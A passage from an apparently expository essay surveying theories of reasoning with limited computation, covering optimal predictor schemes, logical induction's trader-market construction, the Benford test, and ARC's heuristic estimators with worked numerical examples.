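The weight 1/(k log k) makes every row of the table count equally, because the weights of the budgets between one row and the next add up to about 0.48. An advantage of 0.01 at every budget would add the same amount for each row, so its sum would be infinite and the advantage would be too large to ignore. An advantage of 1/log k halves from row to row, so its sum is finite and it counts as small. An advantage of 1/log log k falls more slowly, from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on, so its sum is also infinite.

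The right-hand side grows with J because a rival's running time can also depend on the size of the question. With J = 1,000 and k = 10, a rival that takes J³k² steps takes 10^11, which is the eleventh power of k. In general, the power can be as large as the logarithm of a polynomial in J, which puts the rival up to log log p(J) rows ahead. A rival that is always s rows ahead has a total advantage of at most s/4 over all the rows, which is within the limit. *Improved error space for universal optimal predictor schemes* (Kosoy, 2015) uses the same property of log log k to find a smaller class of permitted errors than the first post's, which makes the existence theorems stronger.

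Even so, the class of errors that count as small is very permissive. Kosoy and Appel prove that any problem solvable in quasi-polynomial time has an estimator whose entire error counts as small, which their theory treats as complete certainty. Babai's method for deciding whether two networks are the same runs in quasi-polynomial time. An estimator could therefore answer 1/2 until its budget was large enough to run that method, then answer correctly, and it would count as certain even while answering 1/2. The log log of a quasi-polynomial budget is only a constant times log log J, so even the largest possible error at every smaller budget stays within the limit.

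The same calculation shows that an estimator can answer 1/2 to every question at every budget up to J^100 and still be optimal, provided it does well at larger budgets. The definition therefore guarantees nothing at a budget that is a fixed polynomial in the size of the question. A reader of *Optimal predictor schemes* asked how fast the budget would have to grow with the size of the question for the excess error to disappear. Kosoy replied that no rate is fast enough. For any proposed rate, the answers might become computable just beyond it, where a rival with the square of the estimator's budget could compute them and the estimator could not. Only the average excess error over budgets, weighted evenly on the log log scale, has to approach zero, and those budgets must extend beyond every quasi-polynomial. Kosoy thought that polynomials could replace quasi-polynomials, but only with extra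 assumptions about the model of computation.

### Storing the best program

The first existence theorem covers every problem, however hard, whose answers are numbers within fixed limits, provided that estimators may use advice of logarithmic length. For each J and k, the advice is the program with the lowest average squared error among all programs that are short enough and run for k steps. The estimator runs this program on the question. Any rival, together with its own advice, can be written as a program of about logarithmic length. With a polynomially larger budget, the estimator has that program among its candidates, so a rival's advantage is at most equivalent to a polynomial increase in budget, which the error class allows.

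Kosoy and Appel describe the construction as rather trivial and say that the hard part is defining the error class. The construction doesn't require a proof that the problem is hard, because if a much better fast program exists, the advice contains it or something about as good, and if none exists, the estimate was already near the best. The theorem also partly answers the worry about π, since it covers any family of questions about π's digits, but it doesn't give the estimates themselves.

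Finding the advice can take a lot of computation. For seven-digit numbers and k = 10^6, one could run each program of up to 20 bits on every number and compare its output with the right answer. There are about 2 million such programs and 9 million numbers, so at a million steps per run the comparison takes about 2 × 10^19 steps, or 570 years at a billion steps a second. For a problem such as whether a given program ever halts, there may be no way to compute the advice, although it still exists by the theorem.

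### Testing every short program

The second existence theorem replaces the stored program with a search. It applies to samplable problems, for which a polynomial-time program can generate random questions from roughly the right distribution, together with answers that are correct on average. The hard-core bit is samplable because the program can pick x itself and never has to invert g. Kosoy and Appel compare samplable problems, very roughly, to those in NP ∩ coNP, where both "yes" and "no" answers have short certificates, such as x in the hard-core bit example.

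*Bounded Solomonoff induction using optimal predictor schemes* already allows individual sampled answers to be wrong. Suppose the task is to estimate how often a given randomised program prints 1. The sampler can run the program once and report 1 if it prints 1 and 0 otherwise. This answer is rarely the exact frequency, but it equals the frequency on average. The noise adds the same amount to every candidate's expected squared error, so it doesn't affect which one is best.

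Given a question and a budget k, the estimator works as follows:

1. It draws about (log k)² sample questions with their answers.
2. It runs every program of up to about log k bits on each sample for k steps and records the average squared error.
3. It picks the program with the lowest average and runs it on the question it was asked, again for k steps.

Learning theorists call this empirical risk minimisation. If the sampler needs no advice, the estimator needs none either. Even then, it is optimal against estimators that use logarithmic advice, because the search tries every string that such advice could contain.

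If all hidden constants are 1 and k = 10^6, the search covers about 2 million programs of up to 20 bits. Running each for 10^6 steps on 400 samples takes about 8 × 10^14 steps, or nearly ten days at a billion steps a second. (The constants in Kosoy and Appel's proof give almost the same total.) The chosen program then answers the question in a thousandth of a second. In general, the search takes around 2k²(log k)² steps. This is polynomial in k, but almost all of the computation goes into choosing the program.

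Twenty bits is also very short for a program, only enough for two and a half characters of ordinary text at eight bits each. A useful program of 100 bits would enter the search only when k reached 2^100, or about 10^30.

The samples may not even identify the best of these tiny programs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true mean, allows some of the 2 million measured scores to be too low by about 0.15. Reducing this error to 0.01 with 99% confidence would take about 96,000 samples and more than six years of computing.

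For the hard-core bit, the search could easily do worse than always answering 1/2, which scores exactly 0.25. A program that answers 3/8 or 5/8 with no relation to b has a true score of 0.266, but the luckiest of 200,000 such programs would score about 0.24 on 400 samples, so the search would choose it over the constant 1/2. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the sampling error allowed in the proof shrinks like 1/√(log k), which is fast enough for the error class. But halving that sampling error means raising k to the fourth power, for example from 10^6 to 10^24.

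The search resembles Leonid Levin's universal search, which runs all programs in turn, gives shorter ones more time, and stops when one produces an answer that passes a check. When factoring 7,614,829, for example, it can check each proposed factor with one division. If a program of b bits finds a factor in t steps, universal search needs at most about 2^b × t steps, apart from the checking. Both methods are impractical because they try exponentially many programs. A commenter on *Quasi-optimal predictors* predicted that using a construction like Levin's for estimates would be "theoretically valid but highly inefficient in practice".

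Levin's search can verify a factor of the number it was given, so when it stops, the answer is right. Nobody can verify a probability of 24% on a single question, so Kosoy and Appel's estimator has to score programs by how they did on other questions, which guarantees only that its estimates are good on average.

### Whether a learner can avoid trying every program

Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference*, study a closely related task and find conditions under which a learner doesn't have to try every program. A hidden randomised program, s bits long, produces a sequence of strings within t steps. The learner sees the earlier strings and has to give a distribution for the next one that is within ε of the true distribution. Their algorithm succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ at a randomly chosen point in the sequence, provided the number of strings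 is at least a constant multiple of s/(ε²δ). For a fixed δ, its running time is polynomial in t and 1/ε.

If ε and δ are both 0.1 and the constant is 1, a hidden 200-bit program requires about 200,000 strings. There are 2^200 (about 10^60) programs of that length, far too many to try.

The method also applies to losses other than prediction error. If each item in the sequence is a question with its answer, the loss is the squared error, and the learner rounds its estimates to the nearest hundredth, the learner has the same task as an estimator. At almost all points in the sequence, the learner's expected loss is close to the lowest any function of the question could achieve, including functions that take far too long to compute directly.

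But Hirahara and Nanashima have to assume that NP problems are easy on average, which would make one-way functions impossible and end modern cryptography. They also report that a weaker goal, predicting well for most hidden programs instead of all of them, is achievable if and only if one-way functions do not exist. So an efficient search of this kind is available only if the hard-core bit is no longer uncertain. If one-way functions exist, as most theorists believe, there is no such general shortcut.

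### Problems with no optimal estimator

Some problems have no optimal estimator unless estimators can use advice. Kosoy and Appel prove this with problems in which all questions of a given size have the same answer. For example, the answer for size J might be whether the Jth program in some list ever halts.

1. Consider a rival with one bit of advice for each size. If we fix the bit at 0 for all sizes, or at 1 for all sizes, the rival becomes an estimator without advice, so P does at least as well up to a small error.
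2. At each size the rival uses one of these two bits. P therefore does at least as well as the rival at every size, up to the sum of two small errors, which is also small.
3. One such rival stores the correct answer for each size and makes no mistakes. P must then be almost free of error too.

So any problem of this kind that has no nearly perfect estimator without advice has no optimal one either. If the questions can be sampled, the conclusion is stronger. A program could then take J alone, generate a question of that size, run P on it, and round the result to get the answer.

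Another theorem covers problems that a program can solve, but only slowly. Suppose again that P is optimal without advice. A program picks a budget k with probability proportional to 1/(k log k), up to a quasi-polynomial limit, then runs P at that budget and rounds the result. The error class bounds the sum of P's errors under these same weights. Raising the limit increases the total weight but not this bound, so a high enough limit makes the program right with probability at least 2/3. Therefore, if no randomised program can solve such a problem in quasi-polynomial time, the problem has no optimal estimator without advice.

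The result extends beyond questions whose answers depend only on their length, which may look artificial. If a reduction that preserves optimal estimators translates such a problem into another, the second problem has no optimal estimator of this type either. The original problems do not conflict with the theorem on samplable problems, because a sampler without advice would have to produce the single answer for each length, which no fast program can compute.

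The most important open case is the class SampNP, which contains the NP problems whose questions can be sampled in polynomial time, with or without their answers. Kosoy and Appel show that this class has a complete problem. The problem is to decide, given a program and an input x, whether some k-bit string y makes the program print 1 within k steps. Random programs generate the inputs. Under suitable conditions, an optimal estimator for this problem would give one for every problem in the class.

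| Advice allowed | Optimal estimator for the complete problem |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic length | Exists |
| A constant number of bits | Unknown |
| None | Unlikely to exist |

The last entry assumes that there is an NP problem with one answer per size that no randomised program can solve in quasi-polynomial time. The argument fails if the estimator is allowed a constant number of bits, because it could then store the answer for each size.

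If NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average, the unknown entry is trivially yes, because an estimator could solve the complete problem almost perfectly. Impagliazzo called this possibility Heuristica, one of several "worlds" consistent with what is known about NP. The entry is also yes if NP problems are easy even in the worst case. If no polynomial-time estimator can solve the complete problem almost perfectly, an optimal one may or may not exist. Kosoy and Appel suggest that this question could divide the remaining worlds in a new way, though they admit that the constant number of bits makes the comparison with Impagliazzo's worlds less clean.

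### Advice as precomputation

Whether the estimators in the first existence theorem are feasible depends on whether we count the computation needed to produce the advice. Kosoy and Appel don't count it when they call the estimators "real-time efficient" and therefore "semi-realistic".

Allowing more advice makes it easier to prove that an optimal estimator exists, because there are more candidates, but it also makes optimality harder to achieve, because the candidates are compared with stronger estimators. The estimator for samplable problems may need no advice, and it is still optimal when compared with estimators that have some.

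Precomputation is sensible if many questions of the same size will follow. As described, the estimator repeats the search for every question, but a reasoner could search once and keep the winning program as advice. For k = 10^6, the search took 8 × 10^14 steps, and each later use of the program takes 10^6. After about 800 million questions, the search would account for less than half of the total steps.

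Finding a short program in advance isn't worthwhile for licence plates, because there are only 9 million seven-digit numbers. Someone could test them all for primality by trial division, using at most about 4 billion divisions, and store the results in a megabyte to look up later. A short program is worth finding in advance only when there are too many questions for a table. But then there are also too many to compare the programs on every question, so they have to be compared on a sample.

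For samplable problems, the search therefore puts an upper limit on the preparation needed, even if that limit is impractically high. Other problems have no such limit in general. Knowing that a best 20-bit program exists does not help a reasoner decide what probability to state if the reasoner cannot get reliable answers to test programs against.

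## Logical induction: a bound on the critics instead of the reasoner

An estimator that tests short programs needs sample questions with reliable answers. In mathematics, a theorem prover can supply the answers, though it may take a very long time to reach the ones that matter. *Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors, describes a reasoner that relies on such a prover. It assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic, and revises the probabilities each day as the prover produces more theorems. Kosoy and Appel limit how much their estimator may compute, whereas logical induction lets the reasoner compute for as long as it needs and limits how much computation is available to critics who look for mistakes in its probabilities.

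*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) explains that a probability function that gives probability 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic cannot be computable, because no program can decide which sentences are theorems. A reasoner that runs on a computer can only approach such a function over time, so its probabilities have to keep changing.

### Sentences as shares

Logical induction treats each sentence as a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on a given day is the probability the reasoner assigns to the sentence, and traders can buy or sell at that price. On day n, a simple prover might list every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

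The value of a sentence's share is unknown until the prover settles the sentence. A trader's holdings therefore have a separate value in each "world". A world assigns true or false to every sentence, following the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agreeing with the theorems proved so far. Possibility in this sense resembles Hacking's personal possibility, because a false claim stays possible until someone refutes it. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount but its possible gains have no limit.

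Suppose the reasoner prices "7,614,829 is composite" at 76 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover finds the factor 271 on day 100, the trader has by then risked $75.24, because the number could still have been prime. From day 100 every share is worth $1, and the trader's profit grows by 24 cents a day forever. The reasoner can avoid this only by eventually raising the price.

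A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy exploits it. The reasoner behind such a market is called a logical inductor. A trader's running time must be polynomial in the day number itself, not in its number of digits, so a trader with a cubic limit may take 10^18 steps on day one million.

Traders can also profit from sentences that the prover never settles. Suppose it proves "A or B" but can prove neither A nor B. A trader who bought ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents has paid $5 for holdings worth at least $10 in every remaining world. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if shares paid only when a proof appeared, their prices would measure whether a sentence is provable, not whether it is true. The continuum hypothesis and its negation would then both be worthless. When shares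 are instead valued by world, exactly one of the two is worth $1 in each world, so the sum of their prices must approach $1.

The price of the continuum hypothesis also cannot fall to zero. A trader could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. Together, the shares would cost less than $1, but there would always be a world in which each was worth $1.

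### How the algorithm sets prices

On each day, the algorithm in *Logical Induction* works as follows:

1. It takes traders from a list of all pairs of a program and a polynomial. It runs each program for the number of steps the polynomial allows, and uses the output if it is a valid strategy. Every polynomial-time strategy appears somewhere on the list. The kth trader starts on day k, so at most n traders are active on day n.
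2. It creates a version of each trader with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on. Suppose the $1 version would be 60 cents down in some world, and its next trade could lose another 80 cents there. The algorithm halves that trade and allows this version no more trades.
3. It adds all the versions into one combined trader, giving the version of trader k with a budget of b dollars a weight of 1/2^(k+b). With these weights, the combined trader can never lose more than $2.
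4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 1/2^n dollars on day n, whichever world turns out to be the real one.

Suitable prices always exist because a strategy must respond continuously to prices, so a tiny change in price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale. One can adjust every price by adding the number of shares the combined trader would buy, or subtracting the number it would sell, while keeping the result between $0 and $1. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the combined trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot gain.

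For example, suppose that at price p one trader buys 0.2 − p shares of a sentence and another buys 3 × (0.6 − p), where a negative number means selling. Together they buy 2 − 4p shares, which is zero at 50 cents. That price is an average of the two opinions, 20 and 60 cents, with three times as much weight on the second.

The combined trader's gains over all days add up to less than $1. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, a version of that trader with a large enough budget could too. The combined trader holds a fixed fraction of that version, so its gains would also be unlimited, which contradicts the $1 limit.

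The same reasoning limits how much an individual trader can win. The other versions can lose at most $2 between them, so the version of trader k with budget b can gain up to 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. This limit is $98,304 for the tenth trader with a budget of $5, and about $7.6 × 10^30 for the hundredth trader with a budget of $1. A pattern that only the hundredth trader exploits could remain mispriced for a very long time without breaking any guarantee. Weights that shrink more slowly, such as 1/k², would lower these limits, but the paper aims for a clear proof, not efficiency.

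### Why the reasoner needs more time than its critics

Sentences about the market's own prices show why traders must respond continuously to prices. One such sentence is "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and a share in it is worth $1; otherwise the share is worth nothing. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would balance the market. With a continuous strategy, the trader buys less and less as the price approaches the point where it starts to sell, so a balancing price exists.

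The same sentence shows that a logical inductor's prices cannot be computed in polynomial time. If they could, a trader could compute the day's price itself and place a fixed order, buying one share if the price is below 50 cents and selling one if not. A fixed order does not take the market price as an input, so it satisfies the continuity rule. The trader would win at least 50 cents on every bet. By waiting for the prover to settle each bet before making the next, it would never risk more than a dollar, and its profit would grow without limit.

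The polynomial bound on traders therefore determines which mistakes the reasoner must eventually correct, and the reasoner needs more than polynomial time to correct them. An optimal polynomial-time estimator, by contrast, has the same kind of limit as its rivals. *Logical Induction* notes that the method also works with other limits on traders. Allowing only linear-time or quadratic-time strategies would give a "dumber" inductor that runs faster. This is the main way to trade accuracy for computation within the theory, but the paper doesn't calculate how much a given change would affect either.

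### Learning a pattern before the proofs arrive

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms cannot prove this in general. The prover can still confirm it for each input n by running the program, but suppose this takes until day 2^n. By day one million the prover has confirmed only the first 19 cases, and it will not confirm the millionth until day 2^1,000,000. Yet a logical inductor's price on day n for "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" approaches $1 as n grows.

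To see why, suppose the price kept falling below 95 cents. A trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect at least 5 cents of profit, and then look for the next cheap share. It would never have more than a dollar at risk, so it would exploit the market. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) shows more generally that if a polynomial-time method can identify a pattern that the prices do not reflect, a trader can use it to profit. The only condition is that a polynomial-time program can write the sentences down, however long their proofs take.

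Logical inductors also learn how sentences are related. Even if nobody can predict which of the three numbers the program will output on input n, the prices of the three possibilities on day n will eventually add up to about $1.

These guarantees don't limit how long learning takes. If the trader in the example buys its first share on day 10, the proof arrives on day 1,024. If it then buys a share of the 1,024th sentence, the next proof arrives on day 2^1,024, a number with 309 digits. By then it may have made only 10 cents. A cleverer trader could profit sooner, but it would still have only 19 confirmed cases on day one million.

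The criterion allows any prices on any particular day. *Logical Induction* proves that changing a market's prices on finitely many days never affects whether it satisfies the criterion. A reasoner could give every sentence a probability of zero on each of the first billion days and still be a logical inductor.

Even a good reasoner can look badly calibrated while it waits for answers. The paper describes a sequence of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. For each cluster, one very remote digit of π determines whether the sentences are all true or all false. If nobody can predict those digits, 50% is the right probability for every sentence. But the seventh cluster contains a million of the first 1,111,111 sentences, so if its sentences are true, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true. A logical inductor's average error is guaranteed to tend to zero if a polynomial-time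 program can work out each answer before the next prediction is due. Without such feedback, the average error may swing forever.

### The Benford test

The Benford test is a simpler case in which the right estimate is known but the answers are out of reach. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, proposed it as a minimum requirement for any method of assigning probabilities quickly. It uses a sequence of powers of 3 that grows extraordinarily fast:

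- The first number is 3³ = 27.
- The second is 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987.
- The third is a tower of exponents, 3^3^3^…, containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes.

The question is whether the nth number begins with a 1. Garrabrant and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever know the answer for the third number.

Under Benford's law, a number's first digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which for d = 1 is log₁₀ 2, or about 30.1%. Mathematicians have proved that the ordinary powers of 3 follow this law. Six of the first twenty begin with a 1. If the first digits in the fast-growing sequence have no pattern that a reasoner could detect in the time available, the best estimate of the probability that a term begins with a 1 is also about 30.1%. A method passes the test if its probability for the nth question approaches log₁₀ 2 as n increases.

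A program that always prints 0.30103 passes, so Garrabrant and colleagues also define a general version. The method must find the right frequency p for every sequence whose answers look like tosses of a coin with probability p of heads. To check this, they let a short program select some of the questions. Among the first m it selects, the fraction of true answers may differ from p by at most

c × (length of the program in bits) × √(log log m) / √m,

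where c is a constant. If c = 1, a 20-bit program that selects a million questions must find a frequency within about 3.2 percentage points of p. Real coin tosses would almost certainly pass for some c. Nobody has proved that the first digits in the fast-growing sequence do, so the claim that 30.1% is the right answer rests on a conjecture.

Their algorithm chooses a probability through a contest. For each candidate probability P, a critic picks a short program that selects a set of questions including the one at hand. A defender replies with another short program that narrows the set. The algorithm then compares P with the fraction of true answers among the questions that both programs select and that it has had time to settle. A large mismatch counts against P, as does a long program from the defender. The algorithm returns the P that does best against its strongest critic.

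This works for any coin-like sequence. If P is close to the true frequency, the defender can always reply with the sequence itself, because no critic can select a part of it whose frequency is very different. If P is wrong, the critic can choose the sequence, and no short reply from the defender will hide the mismatch.

The algorithm has a definite time bound. For the Nth sentence in a list of all sentences, it takes at most about

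T(N) × N⁴ × log T(N)

steps, where T(N) is the time allowed for running each short program or checking an earlier sentence. The factor of N⁴ comes from trying about N probabilities, N critics, N defenders and N earlier sentences. If T(N) = N and all hidden constants are 1, the thousandth sentence takes about 10^16 steps, or nearly four months at a billion steps a second. N also grows exponentially with the length of the sentence. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, a sentence of 20 characters can have a position of around 10^29, so a running time that is polynomial in N is far from polynomial in the length of the question.

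It is also unclear what the algorithm would answer at any size a real computer could handle. Only the first two numbers are small enough to compute, and they begin with 2 and 7, so the frequency of 1s so far is zero. A person reaches 30.1% by comparing the sequence with ordinary powers of 3, and the algorithm might do the same by choosing a class of questions that includes those powers. But the proof shows only that the estimate approaches 30.1% once the algorithm has settled enough questions in the sequence itself, which no physical computer could do.

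Garrabrant and colleagues left open whether a program could both pass the general test and converge to coherent probabilities on sentences that nobody can prove or refute. The logical induction algorithm does both, though it uses a somewhat different definition of an unpredictable sequence. The algorithm has no time bound comparable to the one above.

### Running time, convergence and choosing what to think about

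*Logical Induction* gives no running time for its algorithm, calling it underspecified because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries prices. Elsewhere, the paper describes the running time as "abysmal". One reason is the search for prices. Pricing just 20 sentences in whole cents might require trying up to 10^40 combinations, and whole cents may not be precise enough. To cap losses, the algorithm also has to find the worst world that the theorems still allow, and with 30 basic statements there can be about a billion worlds to check.

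The paper proves that no program can calculate, for every theorem, how long its price will take to get close to $1. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any level below $1, such as 99 cents, and name a day after which the price stays above that level if the sentence is a theorem. We could then decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, which no program can do. We would search for a proof while checking the price against higher and higher levels. If the sentence is a theorem, the search eventually finds a proof. If not, the price settles somewhere below $1, so we eventually find it below one of the levels after the day named for that level.

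This proof depends on sentences that may never be settled, so it doesn't rule out useful bounds for questions like primality, which a calculation of known length can answer. The authors expect a trade-off between the time spent on each day's prices and the number of days the prices take to converge, but leave others to measure it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists the same gap as a research opportunity, since the theory provides no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

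Users also can't direct the computation towards a particular question. Someone interested in Goldbach's conjecture can't restrict the algorithm to sentences that bear on it, and the pedestrian can't have it run just a few more divisions of the number on the plate. Unlike Hay and colleagues' policies, the algorithm does not compare the value of different calculations. Garrabrant and his co-authors suggest that a separate program could use a partly trained inductor to identify facts relevant to a question, and sometimes spend time training the inductor further, but they describe this as speculation.

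Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar approach to decisions. Their agent faces a series of choices and does not have to know every logical truth. It considers efficiently computable hypotheses, each of which recommends actions and predicts a reward. The agent tests every hypothesis infinitely often and follows those that predict high rewards and earn at least that much on average. In a long series of licence plate bets at 10 to 1, for example, a hypothesis might recommend betting on every number that passes the three quick checks and predict an average reward of 1.5 stakes per bet. The true average is about 1.6, so this hypothesis would pass the test, but one that predicted five stakes for the same bets would fail.

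This approach avoids a contradiction that arises when other people predict what an agent will do, as in many games. An agent that knew every logical truth would know its own choice before making it. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a result about which strategies such agents can settle on when they play against each other. But testing each hypothesis infinitely often is again a long-run requirement, so it doesn't determine how many bets the agent will lose before it finds a good hypothesis.

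### Compared with a fixed budget

The simplest way to use a fixed computing budget is to search for a proof for a set time and record only whether the search succeeds. *Math for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this yes-or-no rule with logical induction, which also assigns probabilities to sentences the prover has not reached. Logical induction is more closely comparable to a method that chooses the most accurate estimator within a resource bound.

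| | Best estimator within a fixed budget | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| What the limit applies to | The estimator's own computation | The computation behind each trader's strategy |
| Aim | The lowest average error over a chosen distribution of questions | Prices that no permitted trader can exploit |
| Questions covered | One family of questions at a time | Every sentence in a formal language |
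| Cost | Limited in advance for each answer, but finding the estimator may take far longer | No stated running time, and no computable limit on how long theorems take to reach a high price |

Logical induction needs no distribution of questions because its guarantees apply to every sequence of sentences that a polynomial-time program can list. An estimator with a low average error can still lose to critics who choose which questions to bet on. A logical inductor's guarantees also ensure that it eventually stops losing to such critics, but it must use more computation than they do.

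The wider coverage matters most for a question that has no natural family of similar questions, such as Goldbach's conjecture. A logical inductor gives the conjecture a price without anyone first choosing a set of similar conjectures. If the conjecture is a theorem, its price will eventually approach $1, but possibly not until long after someone has found a proof.

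## Judging an estimate against random sampling at equal cost

Neither optimality nor the logical induction criterion limits the error at any particular budget. Random sampling has a known error at every budget, provided the quantity is an average over cases that one can try. To estimate the fraction p of inputs on which a program prints 1, one runs it on n random inputs and takes the fraction of those runs that print 1. The standard error, which is the typical size of the mistake, is

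√(p(1 − p)/n).

The expected squared error of sampling after n runs is p(1 − p)/n, so doubling the computation halves it. If p is 0.5, an error of 0.01 takes 2,500 runs, regardless of how many possible inputs there are or how the program works. Because we know exactly how sampling's accuracy improves with computation, we can use it as a benchmark. An estimate is good if it is at least as accurate as sampling would be with the same computation.

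Random sampling estimates the probability of rare events poorly. If an event's probability p is one in a million, reducing the error to 10% of p takes about 10^8 runs. After 100,000 runs, there is still a 90% chance that the event has not occurred once.

Analysis can do much better. Suppose we want the fraction of seven-digit numbers that are prime. Integrating 1/ln x over that range takes only a short calculation and predicts 586,291 primes. The true count is 586,081, so the predicted fraction of about 6.5% is off by only 0.002 percentage points. Matching this accuracy by testing randomly chosen numbers would take about 110 million tests, twelve times as many as there are seven-digit numbers.

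### Presuming independence until someone objects

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) look for a general method of making estimates like this one. They work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation. They define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. It always returns an answer, even with no arguments, whereas a proof checker can't settle a claim without a proof.

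Christiano and colleagues' estimator presumes that two claims are independent and multiplies their probabilities unless someone has pointed out a connection. If someone finds one later, the estimate is revised. Kosoy and Appel allow multiplication only after someone has shown that a certain condition holds.

The main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. About 6.3% of the numbers near 7,614,829 are prime. If we presume independence, the chance that x and x + 2 are both prime is 0.063², or 0.40%. But x + 2 is odd whenever x is odd, so the chance that both are odd is 1/2 rather than 1/4, which doubles the estimate. Accounting for divisibility by 3 then lowers the estimate by a quarter. Independence would give a chance of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 that neither number is a multiple of 3, but the actual chance is 1/3, because x must leave remainder 2 when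 divided by 3.

| Connection taken into account | Multiply by | Estimated chance that both are prime |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.40% |
| Divisibility by 2 | 2 | 0.80% |
| Divisibility by 3 | 3/4 | 0.60% |
| Divisibility by 5 | 15/16 | 0.56% |
| Divisibility by all larger primes | about 0.94 | 0.53% |

The last figure agrees with counts of twin primes, but nobody has proved that no further correction is needed. A valid argument can also make an estimate worse. In the table, noticing the connection through 2 moves the estimate from 0.40% to 0.80%, which is twice as far from 0.53%. Christiano and colleagues therefore don't require every argument to improve the estimate, and they expect that someone who chose true arguments to mislead could usually succeed.

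A heuristic estimate can also be completely wrong. The same default gives x and x + 1 a 0.40% chance of both being prime, and implies with probability 1 that there are infinitely many such pairs. The only such pair is 2 and 3, since one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The estimator's probabilities account for chance, but not for the possibility that it hasn't yet been given a crucial argument.

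Mathematicians have long reasoned this way. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites a heuristic argument for Fermat's last theorem that Erdős and Ulam published in 1971, more than two decades before Andrew Wiles proved it. Christiano and colleagues note that a logical inductor would not automatically respond to such an argument, though it could learn to give weight to arguments of this kind after they had predicted well.

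They also estimate how often a small logic circuit with three input bits outputs 1, which happens when exactly one of two intermediate gates is on. Presuming independence throughout gives each intermediate gate a 3/8 probability of being on, and the output a probability of 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8, or about 47%, of being 1. The true figure is 25%, because the two gates share an input and usually have the same value. The estimate is poor by the sampling benchmark, because running the circuit on just four random inputs typically gives about the same error, 22 percentage points.

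### Properties that no known estimator has

Christiano and colleagues want a heuristic estimator to have six properties:

- It estimates a known constant at its actual value.
- Its estimates add up, so the estimate for X + Y is the estimate for X plus the estimate for Y.
- For any proof that a quantity is at least zero, there is an argument that keeps the estimate from falling below zero.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
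- Neither does repeating arguments or changing their order.
- It multiplies the estimates of quantities that no argument connects.

They know of no estimator with all six properties. "Irrelevant" and "connected" also lack precise definitions, so it remains open whether one program could have them all.

The second and third properties are hard to combine. Suppose an estimator accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds, and answers with the midpoint. Let A and B be two bits that are too complicated to prove anything about. For each of the four possible combinations of their values, the estimator can prove only that the probability is between 0 and 1, so it answers 1/2. These answers add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one combination must occur. Christiano and colleagues also describe an estimator that tracks whichever correlations are identified in the arguments. It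 often returns probabilities below 0 or above 1, which a one-line proof rules out.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, much as Kosoy and Appel require that no fast adversary can predict them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Research update* on this work describes a simple version in which the errors must average zero over a distribution of quantities. ARC found this version hard to satisfy even for products of normally distributed variables with only a few simple arguments to consider, and rejected the approach.

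### The matching sampling principle

ARC then adopted a test of performance. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, published in 2025, sets out a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. It holds that for every kind of program there is an estimator that meets three conditions:

1. It takes no longer than N random runs of the program, up to a constant factor.
2. Its average squared error is no larger than the error from N random runs.
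3. It works by deduction from the program's structure.

The estimator may receive a short explanation of the program as advice. The principle averages the error over many random versions of the question so that the advice can't simply contain the answer.

The third condition has no precise definition. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains it as never assuming that untried cases resemble the ones already tried. Its example scores each number up to 2^30 (about a billion) +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone tries 1,000 of these numbers and the scores add up to 40. Sampling estimates the average score over all the numbers as 40/1,000, or 0.04. A deductive estimator treats each untried number as equally likely to score +1 or −1, so its estimate is 40/2^30, which is almost zero. If the scores behave like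 coin tosses, the true average is typically about 0.00003 from zero, and sampling would need around a billion trials to come that close to the true average.

The deductive answer depends on an unproven presumption. ARC holds that whenever such a presumption fails, some argument explains the failure, and that the estimator can take that argument as advice.

Sometimes an estimator can do little better than sampling. Suppose only ten of a circuit's input bits affect its output, and its outputs for the 1,024 settings of those bits have no pattern. With time for 512 runs, the estimator can try half of the settings and treat each remaining output as equally likely to be 0 or 1. Its typical error is about 0.011, compared with 0.022 for 512 random runs. This is why the principle is limited to matching sampling.

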